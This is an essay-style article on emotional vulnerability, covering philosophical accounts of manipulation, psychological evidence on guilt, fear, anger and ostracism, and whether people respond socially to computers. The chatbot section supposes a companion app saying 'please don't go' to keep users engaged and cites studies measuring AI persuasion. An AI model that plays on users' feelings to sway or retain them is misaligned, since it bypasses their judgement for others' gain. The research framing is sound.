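# Emotional vulnerability in dealings with people and with AI systems

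## What it means to engage someone at the level of feeling

Emotional vulnerability is openness to harm or unwanted influence because of what a person feels or has revealed about their feelings. It is part of friendship, family life and love, and also of more casual dealings in which one person cares what another thinks. Philosophers have examined it in work on emotions such as resentment and gratitude, and separately in work on manipulation. Psychologists and computer scientists now ask whether it extends to conversations with AI systems, some of which companies sell as friends or partners.

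Suppose Maya has spent a week with her friend Leo, whose marriage has just ended. On Sunday she packs to go home, because her sister has a birthday on Monday and expects her. Leo says, "Please don't go, I need you." Maya unpacks and stays.

Maya engages with Leo at the level of feeling, which means she treats him as someone whose attitude towards her matters, so that gratitude, guilt, affection or hurt can arise. She feels worry, guilt at the thought of leaving, and perhaps some warmth because he needs her, and these feelings influence what she does next. A stranger who overheard Leo would also have learned that he was unhappy, but might not have become any more involved.

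### The participant and the objective attitude

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson described this kind of engagement in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), an essay on whether people would have to give up resentment and blame if determinism were true. He began from the commonplace, as he called it, that people care very much about the attitudes and intentions of others towards them. Having one's hand trodden on by accident may hurt as much as having it trodden on out of contempt, but the contempt will provoke a resentment that the accident would not. Similarly, a person has reason to be grateful for a benefit that comes from another's goodwill, but not for one that is a side effect of the other's plans.

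Strawson called the stance from which such reactions arise the "participant attitude". He contrasted it with the "objective attitude", in which one person sees another as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. People tend to take the objective attitude toward very young children and the severely disturbed. It leaves room for fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but it excludes resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, anger and the love that two adults feel for each other. Someone who takes a wholly objective view of another person can negotiate with him but can only pretend to quarrel.

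Adults can also take the objective attitude towards one another, and Strawson mentions that they sometimes use it as a refuge from the strains of involvement. Maya could step back on Sunday and think of Leo as a man in the second week of a separation, whose distress will probably ease by Thursday. She could still feel for him while doing this, because the two attitudes, though deeply opposed, do not wholly exclude each other. However, Strawson doubted that people could keep up such detachment for long or towards everyone, and he thought that trying would isolate them.

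If he is right, detachment protects people but shuts out gratitude and mutual affection along with resentment. He offered no data for any of this and described his own language as unscientific and imprecise. The contrast between engagement and detachment helps identify which reactions to look for, but how often those reactions lead to harm is an empirical question.

### Hurt and manipulation

Hurt is emotional pain at another's rejection, contempt, betrayal or departure, whether or not anyone meant to influence the person who feels it. Suppose Maya goes home after all. Leo may feel painfully abandoned, though no one has manipulated him and Maya has only kept a promise to her sister. Hurt doesn't require material loss either. Strawson observed that the injury in rudeness, insult and studied indifference lies mainly in the attitude they display.

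Emotional manipulation is influence that works on a person's feelings in a way that bypasses or distorts their judgement. It doesn't have to hurt the person, and it can even benefit them. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan recalls how Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends pay him for a turn. He manipulates them, but they are no worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) gives the example of a man who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman from breaking her own resolution not to return to an abusive partner. So a person's contentment or distress is poor evidence of whether they have been manipulated.

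People are emotionally vulnerable when their feelings can give others the power to hurt them, or when the feelings they have shown can reveal how to pressure them. They usually become vulnerable in these ways by trusting someone, which involves accepting that exposure.

### Did Leo manipulate Maya?

That depends on facts the story leaves out and on a definition that philosophers dispute. Here are four ways to fill in the facts.

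- The honest plea: Leo is desperate, and he believes that his state should count for more than a birthday.
- The feigned plea: Leo has been sleeping well for days. He wants help with some furniture on Monday, knows that Maya would not stay for that, and puts a break in his voice.
- The knowing sulk: Leo announces that if Maya leaves he will not speak to her for a month. He knows that her sister has the better claim.
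- The entitled sulk: Leo makes the same announcement, but sincerely believes that a friend in his position comes first.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compared belief, desire and emotion to levers that a manipulator tries to move away from their proper settings. In his account, beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should follow what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to facts in proportion to their importance. In one of his examples, Jack wants to spend the holidays with his own family. His partner Jill fears that her employer will lay people off, and Jack reminds her of this so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully. Jill's fear may be entirely reasonable, but it has no bearing on where to spend the holidays.

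Noggle holds that the influencer's own opinion determines the proper setting, and he defends this by analogy with lying. A person who sincerely says something false does not lie, and in the same way a person who sincerely tries to produce a fitting emotion does not manipulate. On this view, someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, to make a listener feel the sadness he thinks their suffering deserves, is plausibly engaged in moral persuasion. The feigned plea and the knowing sulk both count as manipulation. The entitled sulk does not, and Noggle accepts that people with an inflated sense of their own importance may be selfish without being manipulative. Other philosophers find this too lenient toward sincere influencers, and hold that whether influence is manipulative depends on whether the emotion is really out of place, whatever the influencer thinks. Noggle admits that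 his standard is also hard to apply, because an observer would have to know what Leo believes Maya ought to feel.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this view at length. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Roessler and Susser, 2019) describes online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Leo's feigned plea fits the definition well, since Maya knows he wants her to stay and the plea works because she misunderstands why. His sulks do not fit, because he is open about what he is doing. Critics object that guilt trips and nagging are standard examples of manipulation, yet are easy to notice. Defenders reply that a person who sees the pressure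 can weigh it like any other consideration, and so still makes up her own mind. They seem to underrate how much a threat to a friendship can move someone who sees it clearly.

Another account of manipulation focuses on pressure. In their 1986 work on medical consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagined a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it for the sake of the relationship, though the doctor has neither convinced nor forced him. On this view, manipulation lies between rational persuasion and coercion, where refusing has a bad consequence that a person could still reasonably accept. Both sulks count as manipulation, whether or not Leo is sincere. An honest plea barely counts, if at all, because Leo reports his distress without threatening to add to Maya's. Most philosophers who defend this account claim only that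 pressure is one form of manipulation, so they can still condemn the feigned plea on other grounds.

| Version of the case | Away from what the influencer thinks fitting | Hidden influence | Pressure short of coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plea | No | No | Barely, if at all |
| Feigned plea | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Knowing sulk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Entitled sulk | No | No | Yes |

All three accounts treat the honest plea as more or less acceptable, and there is no version of the plea that all three condemn. In later work, Noggle has tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both induce mistakes, pressure doing so through weakness of will. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case.

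The dispute matters in practice because researchers must define manipulation by AI systems before they can count it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a common definition, in which the target isn't fully aware of the influence or doesn't fully understand it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), requires that the influence deliberately circumvent or weaken the target's capacity to reason. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats concealment, exploiting weaknesses and tailoring influence to an individual as typical features, not all of which need be present. An open guilt trip might therefore count as manipulation in one study but not in another.

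### Chatbots, trials and effect sizes

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. A chatbot is a program that people converse with, and most are now built on language models. A companion app offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant.

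Suppose a chatbot produces Leo's sentence as a user is about to close the app. Noggle's 1996 account depends on what the influencer thinks is fitting, and it is far from clear that a language model thinks anything is fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several responses. One could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. One could also place the fault in a lack of concern about how the influence works, including a designer's failure to take sufficient care. The entry does not settle on any of these, but an experiment can still measure how the sentence affects the people who read it.

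The most informative design for this purpose is the randomised trial, in which researchers assign treatments by chance. Without random assignment, it is hard to tell what caused a difference between groups. If heavy users of companion apps were lonelier than other people, the apps might have made them lonely, or lonely people might have sought out the apps. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference that is too large to be due to chance must come from the treatment.

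It still matters what the control group receives instead of the treatment. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues asked people to rate their opinion on a topic in public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, once at the start and again at the end. In between, some discussed the topic with a language model for at least five exchanges, while the control group turned over cards with information on it. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. The comparison therefore isolates what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, rather than the whole effect of one-sided information. A change of opinion also doesn't prove manipulation, since honest arguments may have caused it, so the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

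Effect sizes put the difference between two groups on a standard scale. For averages the usual measure is *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For proportions it is *h*, which equals 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂, with the angles in radians. In a hypothetical example, 400 people chat with a program and then say goodbye. Half of them, chosen at random, get a plain farewell and stay for another 10 minutes on average. The other half get "please don't go" and stay for an average of 12. If the standard deviation is 10 minutes, *d* is (12 − 10)/10, or 0.2. If 40% of the first group and 50% of the second send at least one more message, *h* is also about 0.2. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels are only a rough guide, since an effect this small could still matter to a company with a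 million users, where one extra person in ten is 100,000 people.

### Two questions

Does responding to people with feeling expose someone to manipulation and hurt that they would avoid by staying detached? Does the same happen when the other party is an AI system?

Answering the question about people requires comparing those who are more emotionally involved with those who are less so. If people gave in to a friend's plea that they would refuse from a stranger, or if rejection hurt more when the other person's opinion mattered more to them, that would suggest the answer is yes. If detached people went astray just as often, perhaps because false information is the main cause and feelings add little, that would suggest the answer is no. The answer should also account for the costs of detachment, if Strawson was right about them.

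Emotional vulnerability to an AI system requires carry-over, meaning that an emotional response first known from dealings between people also occurs towards the system. Showing that people feel something is not enough, since people can cry at a film without acting on the feeling. For a finding of manipulation, the response must also change what people choose, reveal or pay, compared with people whose chatbot does not appeal to their feelings. If a warm chatbot and a neutral one influenced people equally, the influence would be real, but emotional vulnerability would not explain it. A finding of hurt does not require a change in behaviour. Users who grieve when a company alters or withdraws an AI companion are hurt, even if nobody set out to influence them.

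## Why emotional openness exposes people to one another

The argument that feeling exposes people to harm combines claims that philosophers and psychologists have mostly defended separately. It runs as follows.

1. People who respond to someone with feeling show what they care about and fear to lose. If they also trust that person, they let him or her come close enough to harm it.
2. The emotions that one person displays change what other people do, partly by making them feel something.
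3. Rejection hurts even when nothing else depends on it.
4. Some people know all this and use it deliberately.

Conclusion: People who engage with others at the level of feeling are open to manipulation and hurt that they would escape by staying detached.

The conclusion compares involved people with detached ones, but none of the premises does. Displayed emotions might change onlookers' behaviour simply because onlookers draw sensible inferences from them, which a detached onlooker could also do. For the conclusion to follow, a person's involvement must also affect how they respond to those emotions.

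### What feelings reveal

In *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, Martha Nussbaum describes learning, while lecturing in Dublin, that her mother was in hospital with a massive infection after an operation and might die. On the flight home she swung between hope and fear, and felt angry at the doctors, herself, and the flight attendants, who kept smiling as if everything were normal. When she landed and phoned the hospital, a nurse told her that her mother had died twenty minutes earlier.

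Nussbaum, an American philosopher, uses the story to defend a version of the ancient Stoic view that emotions are judgements that ascribe great importance to people and things outside one's control. In her fear, she saw her mother as both precious and in danger. She would not have been afraid if she had cared about her mother no more than about a branch on a tree near her house. To have an emotion is therefore to acknowledge that one is needy and not self-sufficient. Philosophers dispute whether an emotion simply is a judgement, but the weaker claim that emotions involve such judgements is enough for the argument. If they do, anyone who can see what a person fears or grieves over has learned something about what can hurt that person.

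Damaging what someone values takes more than knowing what it is. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier explained that people give others the ability to do that damage by trusting them. She defined trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Trust differs from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to set their clocks, and if he had slept in one morning they would have been disappointed, but not let down by him. People who trust someone count on that person's goodwill, so the person can betray them if it runs out.

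Baier argues that people take this risk because they cannot create or look after most of what they value by themselves. Her list includes health, reputation, children and conversation. Anyone well placed to help with these things is also well placed to harm them. The helper also needs some discretion. A woman who confides her troubles to a friend trusts the friend to listen and keep the matter private, but leaves the friend to judge how to respond and perhaps when to tell someone else. This discretion makes the friend useful, but she could also use it to do harm and pass it off as an honest mistake.

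Maya may never have decided to accept any of this. Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, denied that trust has to start with a voluntary act or that the truster must think of betrayal. In her earlier paper, she remarked that people notice trust as they notice air, when it becomes scarce or polluted.

However, Baier was writing about trust in general, including trust in surgeons, postmen and strangers in a library, and much of that involves little feeling. People can also show feeling to someone they do not trust, as when they cry on a train. The first premise therefore combines exposure through what others know with exposure through what others can do. The two usually occur together in friendship and love.

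Experiments show that people sometimes exploit what others' feelings reveal. The psychologists Gerben van Kleef and Stéphane Côté (2022) reviewed research on how one person's emotional expressions affect others in *The Social Effects of Emotions*. Negotiators who faced a happy counterpart demanded more and conceded less than those who faced a neutral one, because they took the happy person to be lenient. When a counterpart expressed guilt or regret, negotiators inferred that he had claimed too much earlier and conceded less to him, even though they liked him better. When people are cooperating, similar displays tend to help the person showing the emotion. People are more willing to trust someone with resources if he looks embarrassed after a lapse, and expressions of sadness tend to bring offers of help. Revealing a feeling seems to harm a person mainly when someone else stands to gain from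 that person's loss. Van Kleef and Côté acknowledge that the evidence on guilt and embarrassment is still thin.

### How displayed emotion changes behaviour

Suppose Leo's voice shakes as he asks Maya to stay. According to van Kleef's "emotions as social information" model, set out in *How Emotions Regulate Social Life* (2009), this can influence her in two ways. She may draw conclusions, for instance that he is doing worse than she thought. She may also react emotionally, by catching his sadness, feeling compassion or guilt, or liking him more or less than before. The model predicts that her conclusions will matter more when she is willing and able to think carefully and finds the display appropriate, and that her feelings will matter more otherwise.

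*Emotion in social conflict*, Van Kleef's doctoral thesis (2004), describes the best-known test, which concerns anger. Each of 128 students in Amsterdam sat alone at a computer and tried to sell a consignment of mobile phones to a program that they believed was another student. They bargained over the price, the warranty and the service contract. Each combination earned the seller up to 760 points, which were converted into lottery tickets. Sellers who reached no deal could not enter the lottery, so they had a reason to concede as well as to hold out.

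The buyer's offers followed a script that raised their value to the seller from 110 to 285 points over six rounds. After the first, third and fifth rounds, the seller saw a message in which the buyer explained his next offer. The messages contained typing errors to make them look real, and the seller believed the buyer did not know they would be passed on. Each seller was randomly assigned a buyer who seemed angry, seemed happy or showed no emotion.

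*The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004) reported that sellers conceded more to an angry buyer than to a happy one. This fits the idea that sellers took the anger as a clue that the buyer was close to his limit, and gave way to save the deal. If the anger had been contagious, they should have become angry and dug in. A second experiment traced the difference in concessions to what sellers inferred about the buyer's limit. FORRT, a project that keeps an atlas of replications, lists one direct replication of this work, by Pollmann and colleagues in 2017. They found almost the same pattern and judged the effect robust and of medium size.

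These experiments are good evidence that displayed emotion changes behaviour, but weak evidence that feeling exposes people to harm. A seller who cared nothing about the buyer could have made the same inference. In related experiments that van Kleef and Côté describe, only negotiators with the time and inclination to think gave more to an angry counterpart, while those under time pressure treated angry and happy counterparts alike.

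Disappointment and sadness support the argument better. In one series of negotiation studies, negotiators felt more guilt about a counterpart's disappointment when the counterpart belonged to their own group. Sadness aroused concern only when the situation gave people a reason for it, such as working together or expecting to meet again. In both comparisons, the display stayed the same, but people responded more when the other person mattered more to them. Showing disappointment or worry can also win concessions, so it can affect what people do as well as how they feel.

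Negotiators with less power concede more to an angry counterpart than negotiators with more power do. In one study, weaker negotiators also felt more fear when a stronger counterpart got angry than stronger negotiators did when a weaker one got angry.

Feelings can also pass between people through text alone. In studies of online bargaining and teamwork, people caught anger and happiness from messages. Psychologists once explained such contagion mainly by mimicry, in which people copy a facial expression and then start to feel the matching emotion. Van Kleef and Côté consider the evidence for that explanation mixed at best, and people reading messages have no face to copy. They may instead imagine the other person's position, or take the emotion as a sign of what is going on, but few studies test these explanations directly.

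Displays of emotion can also fail or backfire. Rice University (2018) describes two studies, one with 226 students who negotiated face to face and one with 170 people who negotiated online. Concessions rose with the intensity of a negotiator's anger up to a point, and then fell. In one experiment that van Kleef and Côté report, negotiators who had given in to an angry counterpart later took revenge by secretly assigning him unpleasant tasks. When researchers pool the negotiation studies, they also find that expressing negative emotions wins concessions but reduces trust.

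An influential 2008 paper reported that anger backfires in bargaining when the other side has little to lose if its offer is rejected. Skorb and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated the experiment under three protocols. The effect averaged one ninth of its original size and was significant under only one protocol. FORRT lists two failed replications of the 2008 paper and one with mixed results. Anger may still backfire under these conditions, but the 2008 experiment is weak evidence that it does.

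### Guilt and fear in persuasion

Researchers who study public messages have tested appeals to fear and guilt on far more people. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled studies with 27,372 participants. It compared people who saw messages meant to frighten them, for example about disease or accidents, with people who saw messages that were less frightening or not frightening at all. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was *d* = 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger.

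Guilt has a smaller effect. *When Guilt Works* (Peng et al., 2023) combined 26 studies with 7,512 participants and found an average effect of 0.19 on a scale almost the same as *d*. The effect varied with how responsible people were for the harm, how close they were to the victim, and whether the message suggested a way to make amends. The average combines several outcomes, including how guilty people felt, so it does not measure how many people went on to act.

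Both figures are far lower than one would expect if guilt and fear overrode judgement, but they come largely from messages that organisations send to strangers. A friend knows which of a person's fears are strongest and can bring them up repeatedly, and the person cares what the friend thinks. Guilt and fear might therefore be much more powerful between friends, but the pooled studies do not test this.

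They do not measure manipulation either, because their averages combine the effect of the emotion with the effect of any true information that came with it, such as a warning that smoking causes cancer.

### Rejection by strangers

Psychologists have studied rejection most extensively with Cyberball, a computer game in which a few cartoon players throw a ball to one another. The participant believes real people control the other players, but a program does. In the inclusion condition, the participant gets the ball as often as everyone else. In the exclusion condition, the others throw it to the participant twice at the start and then never again. They give no reason, and nothing depends on who has the ball.

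*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 studies that used the game Cyberball, with 11,869 participants in total. On the first measure after the game, usually of mood or a feeling such as belonging or self-esteem, excluded people scored 1.36 standard deviations worse than included people. If scores follow a bell curve, the average excluded player felt worse than about 91% of the included ones. On the last measure, taken on average about five minutes after the game, the gap was 0.73 standard deviations. The effect did not depend on the number of players, the length of the game, or the participants' age, gender or country.

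The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Asking people about belonging just after others have kept the ball to themselves comes close to asking what happened, which probably inflates the immediate figure. Smaller studies also tended to find larger effects. Hartgerink and colleagues doubt that selective publication explains this, because an effect this large would have been easy to detect even in small samples. Results also varied widely between studies, and the variation they report implies that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between a drop of more than three standard deviations and a slight improvement. Still, the average effect is large enough to support the basic finding that a few minutes of trivial exclusion make most people feel worse.

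The psychologist Kipling Williams, who developed the game, predicted that the immediate pain works like a reflex, so circumstances should make little difference until people have had time to think. Hartgerink and colleagues tested this on the 52 studies that also varied the situation or compared different kinds of people. These differences changed the immediate effect by about 0.46 standard deviations on average, so the pain depends on circumstances from the start.

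Exclusion can hurt even when people neither like nor respect those who exclude them. In an experiment by Gonsalkorale and Williams (2007), being left out of a game still hurt participants who believed the other players belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. This supports the premise about rejection but weakens the conclusion. If exclusion by strangers and even by racists is painful, people cannot avoid the pain merely by caring little about the individuals concerned. The pain may still be worse and last longer when a loved one causes it, but a five-minute experiment with strangers cannot test this. Williams's theory also includes a stage of helplessness and depression after months or years of exclusion, which researchers cannot ethically produce in a laboratory.

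In some Cyberball studies, excluded players became more open to social influence, and in others they became more aggressive. Excluded people may comply if they still hope to be let back in and retaliate if they have given up, so whether exclusion gives others leverage depends partly on that hope.

### Deliberate use

These effects can all occur unintentionally, but some people intend them. In *Emotional Intelligence, Machiavellianism and Emotional Manipulation*, Austin, Farrelly and colleagues (2007) tried to identify such people with a questionnaire. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements about managing others' feelings for their own ends, such as knowing how to embarrass someone into stopping what they are doing. The researchers gave the questionnaire to 199 people, mostly students, along with tests of emotional intelligence and of Machiavellianism, a cynical and calculating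 attitude to other people.

People with higher scores on the manipulation scale tended to be more Machiavellian, but they were neither more nor less emotionally intelligent. Machiavellians scored lower than average on emotional intelligence. The scale therefore identifies people who say they play on others' feelings, but it does not show that they do so often or successfully. Some may be boasting, and a skilled manipulator may see no reason to admit to it on a questionnaire. *Able and Willing* (Hyde and Grieve, 2014) later argued for measuring the ability to manipulate separately from the willingness, since a person who knows how to make a friend feel guilty may never want to.

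A person induces guilt by presenting his suffering as the result of what someone else has done or is about to do, and letting her see that giving way would relieve it. Leo's knowing sulk works like this. He doesn't need to ask for anything, because Maya can work out what would end the silence. The research on disappointment suggests that he would have more success with her than with a stranger, who would feel less guilt at letting him down.

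A sulk also threatens rejection. In group experiments that van Kleef and Côté describe, people who disagreed with the majority took its anger as a sign that the group was about to exclude them. They gave way only if their position in the group was insecure and they wanted to stay.

Intermittent kindness works over a longer time, as one person is warm, then cold, then warm again, and the other cannot predict the changes. Relief when affection returns may strengthen the attachment, and if kindness has always come back before, there is never a clear moment to stop hoping for it. Self-blame may be another reason intermittent kindness works. In an experiment on negotiation, people tended to blame their own behaviour when a counterpart went from happy to angry, but put constant anger down to the counterpart's character. Someone who has known a partner's warmth may similarly respond to his coldness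 by asking what she did wrong.

The evidence from real relationships is suggestive but weaker. Dutton and Painter (1993), in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, interviewed 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. Women who had experienced more extreme swings between good and bad treatment, and a greater imbalance of power, tended to remain more attached six months later. Because the study was observational, it cannot establish that these conditions caused the attachment. The women also described the relationships in retrospect, and stronger attachment may have led some of them to remember more good periods. Nor does the study show that the partners alternated deliberately, and intermittent kindness can strengthen attachment even when it is unplanned.

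### Emotions as responses to reasons

A defender of emotion can reply that feeling is often a form of understanding, though the argument treats it as a weak spot. On Nussbaum's account, anger requires believing that someone has willingly done significant damage to oneself or to something one cares about, and that it would be right for that person to be punished. If the angry person stops believing one of these things, the anger should change or fade. Nussbaum's own anger at the flight attendants disappeared quickly once it occurred to her that they had not meant to disturb her. Such emotions can be accurate or mistaken, and an emotional appeal can help someone see the world correctly. Maya learns from Leo's honest plea that he is in a bad way. If she felt nothing, she would probably have missed something about how much it mattered.

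People are somewhat selective about which emotions they respond to. In negotiations, anger had more effect when it was clearly about the other side's conduct than when it seemed to have another cause. When a partner's smiles or anger looked fake, people trusted that partner less and cooperated less.

This defence shows that not all emotional influence is manipulation, but it also helps to explain how manipulation works. If guilt depends on the belief that one is letting a friend down, someone who can plant that belief can produce the guilt, as Leo does with his feigned plea. A manipulator can also use a true belief, such as Jill's reasonable fear for her job in Noggle's example. Feelings also don't always change as quickly as beliefs. A person may know that a spider is harmless and still be unable to touch it.

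A detached person who believed Leo would be just as mistaken about how he was sleeping, but she could check more easily. If Maya asked Leo to prove that he was unhappy, she would insult him and perhaps damage the friendship. Baier observed that trust needs tact and a willingness to forgive in order to last, and that what people tactfully overlook may turn out to be disguised ill will. Involvement therefore adds to the risk of deception by making suspicion harder to act on. This seems to be a better reason to accept the argument's conclusion than any general claim that feelings impair judgment.

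### The costs of detachment

Detachment can also harm relationships. In an experiment that van Kleef and Côté describe, pairs of women discussed an upsetting topic, and the researchers told one woman in some of the pairs to hide her emotions. Her partner felt less rapport with her and was less willing to become friends. In a longitudinal study, people who suppressed feelings such as sadness and anxiety felt that they received less support from their peers. Willingness to express distress and anxiety was associated with forming more and closer friendships. The researchers in the longitudinal study did not assign anyone to suppress their feelings, so something else may explain why those who did felt less supported. But some of the evidence on expressing distress is experimental, like the study of pairs, and all of it fits Strawson's suspicion that people who try to stay detached will end up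 isolated.

Detachment may also impair judgement. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) asked people with damage to the front of the brain to draw cards from four decks, two of which paid more at first but lost money overall. Healthy people gradually learned to avoid these two, while the patients kept choosing them. The researchers attributed this to a lack of the emotional signals that normally warn people off bad choices. Critics have replied that healthy players often know consciously which decks are better, and that brain damage may affect learning and memory as well as emotion. The study therefore gives only modest support to the idea that a person without feelings would choose badly.

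People also learn from each other's emotions. In one study, participants who watched someone break the rules of a tea ceremony were more likely to work out the correct rule when the other people present looked angry than when they looked sad or neutral. Someone who ignored displays of emotion would be harder to pressure, but she would also learn less about what others expect of her. She might still get much of this information by observing emotions without sharing them, as an anthropologist might, but she would lose the friendship, at least if Baier is right that trust involves counting on another's goodwill rather than merely predicting his behaviour.

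Emotional involvement makes people vulnerable, but its benefits can be worth the risk, which weakens the case for staying detached. People who stayed detached would avoid some manipulation and hurt, but they would lose friends and some of the knowledge that comes from other people's feelings. It would also still hurt them to be excluded by strangers.

### When both people can be hurt

If Leo can hurt Maya, she can usually hurt him too. He needs her company, he has told her about his marriage, and he would lose a friend and a confidant if she found out he had faked his distress. These risks give him a reason to be honest even when his affection for her does not. Baier thought the best reason to trust another person with something one values is that the person values it too, and that being loved by that person is the best evidence of this. People who value the same thing in this way harm themselves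 if they damage it.

Negotiation studies offer some support for the idea that fear of retaliation might restrain people. Negotiators who expressed anger while forming coalitions got a larger share if they ended up in the final coalition, but others disliked them and were less willing to include them. Together with the secret revenge that some people take after giving in, this suggests that emotional pressure can backfire on the people who use it. But they may not have known about these consequences, which can only restrain people who are aware of them.

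Mutual vulnerability also restrains people much less when it is unequal. Baier gave the example of a baby, who depends on its parents for everything but at first has very little power to hurt them, though that power grows with age. She also considered a traditional marriage in which a husband trusts his wife with the care of their children, while she depends on him for money and perhaps for her physical safety. The marriage may be quite stable even if each suspects that the other would do harm if they could get away with it, because both might still find it sensible to carry on. Stability between two people who can hurt each other is therefore poor evidence that they treat each other well.

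Baier proposed testing whether a trusting relationship is morally decent by asking what each person relies on in the other to keep it going, and whether that would survive if the other knew. Maya can learn that Leo relies on her love for him without loving him less, but if he relies on her being too gullible to notice when he pretends, she should start to become less gullible as soon as she realises it. Relying on someone's fear usually fails the test too, because a person who learns that someone is counting on her fear will look for ways to become less vulnerable.

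The test has exceptions, some of which Baier noted. For instance, police officers can properly rely on some fear of punishment. More seriously, the test depends on people having the normal self-respect to resent being used. A person who has come to think she deserves coldness may go on feeling guilty even after she discovers that her partner relies on her guilt. The test also applies to two people at a time, and Baier worried that this leaves out their network of other relationships. Maya's sister, for example, might see through Leo's performance and say so, and someone with no such friends or relatives would be easier to deceive.

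Some manipulators also escape the restraint altogether. A person who commits romance fraud pretends to love someone to get their money, and loses nothing he values when the victim is hurt. His invented stories of illness and debt make him appear vulnerable. The victim may feel safer after hearing them because both people seem to have something to lose.

### How far the argument holds

Rejection hurts under a wide range of conditions, even when people are hardly involved with those who reject them. This finding therefore gives little support to the argument that emotional openness exposes people to one another. An experiment that randomly excluded people from groups of friends and groups of strangers would show how much caring adds to the hurt. Without one, it is reasonable to believe that rejection by loved ones is worse, but Cyberball studies have not measured by how much.

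Feelings generally reveal what people value. Whether this harms them depends on whether others have competing interests and the means to act on what they learn. Displayed emotion also changes how others behave in many settings, though often because observers draw conclusions they could have drawn without feeling anything themselves. Emotional involvement matters most clearly for guilt and sympathy, which are stronger when the other person belongs to the same group or when people expect to deal with that person again. Appeals to guilt and fear have small average effects on strangers, and anger becomes less effective when it is too intense.

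Some people almost certainly exploit these responses, but no good estimate exists of how many do so or how often they succeed. They are probably most dangerous when they have little to lose and the other person cannot easily leave or cannot check their claims. With these qualifications, the argument is sound about manipulation, because involvement makes people easier to sway through guilt and sympathy and more reluctant to question what they hear. The argument is weaker about hurt, since detachment from particular people seems to offer only partial protection.

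## Whether people respond to machines as they do to people

The feelings that make people easier for a friend to sway may not all extend to AI systems. Someone might pity a robot, for example, without feeling any duty to be polite to it. It is therefore best to consider each feeling separately, asking how strong it is compared with the same feeling toward a person and how much it weakens when people know they are dealing with a machine.

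### Politeness to computers

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass claimed that people automatically apply social rules to computers, without believing that computers are human. Researchers call this the "computers are social actors" theory. Reeves and Nass argued that the brain evolved quick responses to cues such as praise because, for nearly all of human history, only living creatures, and mostly other people, behaved in socially complex ways. It has had no time, they argued, to evolve separate responses for machines. They thought everyone responds to computers this way, whatever their age or experience with them.

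People who ask about their own performance usually hear a kinder answer than a third party would. One of the founding experiments, from 1994, tested whether people treat computers the same way. Students read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and took a 12-question test. The computer then displayed their results and praise for its own teaching. The students rated the session either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, a gap of roughly 1.5 standard deviations, though each group had only ten students.

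Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people in the Netherlands, whose average age was 23. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7, and the effect size was *d* = −0.03. The sample was large enough to rule out an effect close to the original, but not a small one.

Heyselaar concludes that people treat computers socially only while the technology is new to them. She also mentions that participants may have been polite to both computers because people today assume all computers are connected. Her figures give this some support, because both averages are close to the average score students gave in 1994 when they were being polite. But comparing scores across 28 years and two countries is risky, and nobody asked the participants what they assumed.

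A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect but older adults do, especially those between 43 and 51. Many people of that age were students or teenagers when Nass ran his experiments. The result fits the idea that people keep habits they formed when computers were unfamiliar, and it contradicts the claim that everyone responds socially to computers.

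These findings don't establish how people respond to chatbots. The 1994 experiment deliberately used a computer with hardly any human features. It referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I", and used no emotional language. Companion apps have all the human features that the experimenters left out.

### Exclusion by a computer

Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, tried to make exclusion from the ball-throwing game Cyberball so trivial that it would no longer hurt. They convinced some participants that a computer controlled the other players. Being left out still lowered their sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence, about as much as it did for participants who thought the players were people. In a second study, the researchers also told some participants that the other players, human or computer, were only following instructions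 about where to throw, but exclusion remained about as unpleasant.

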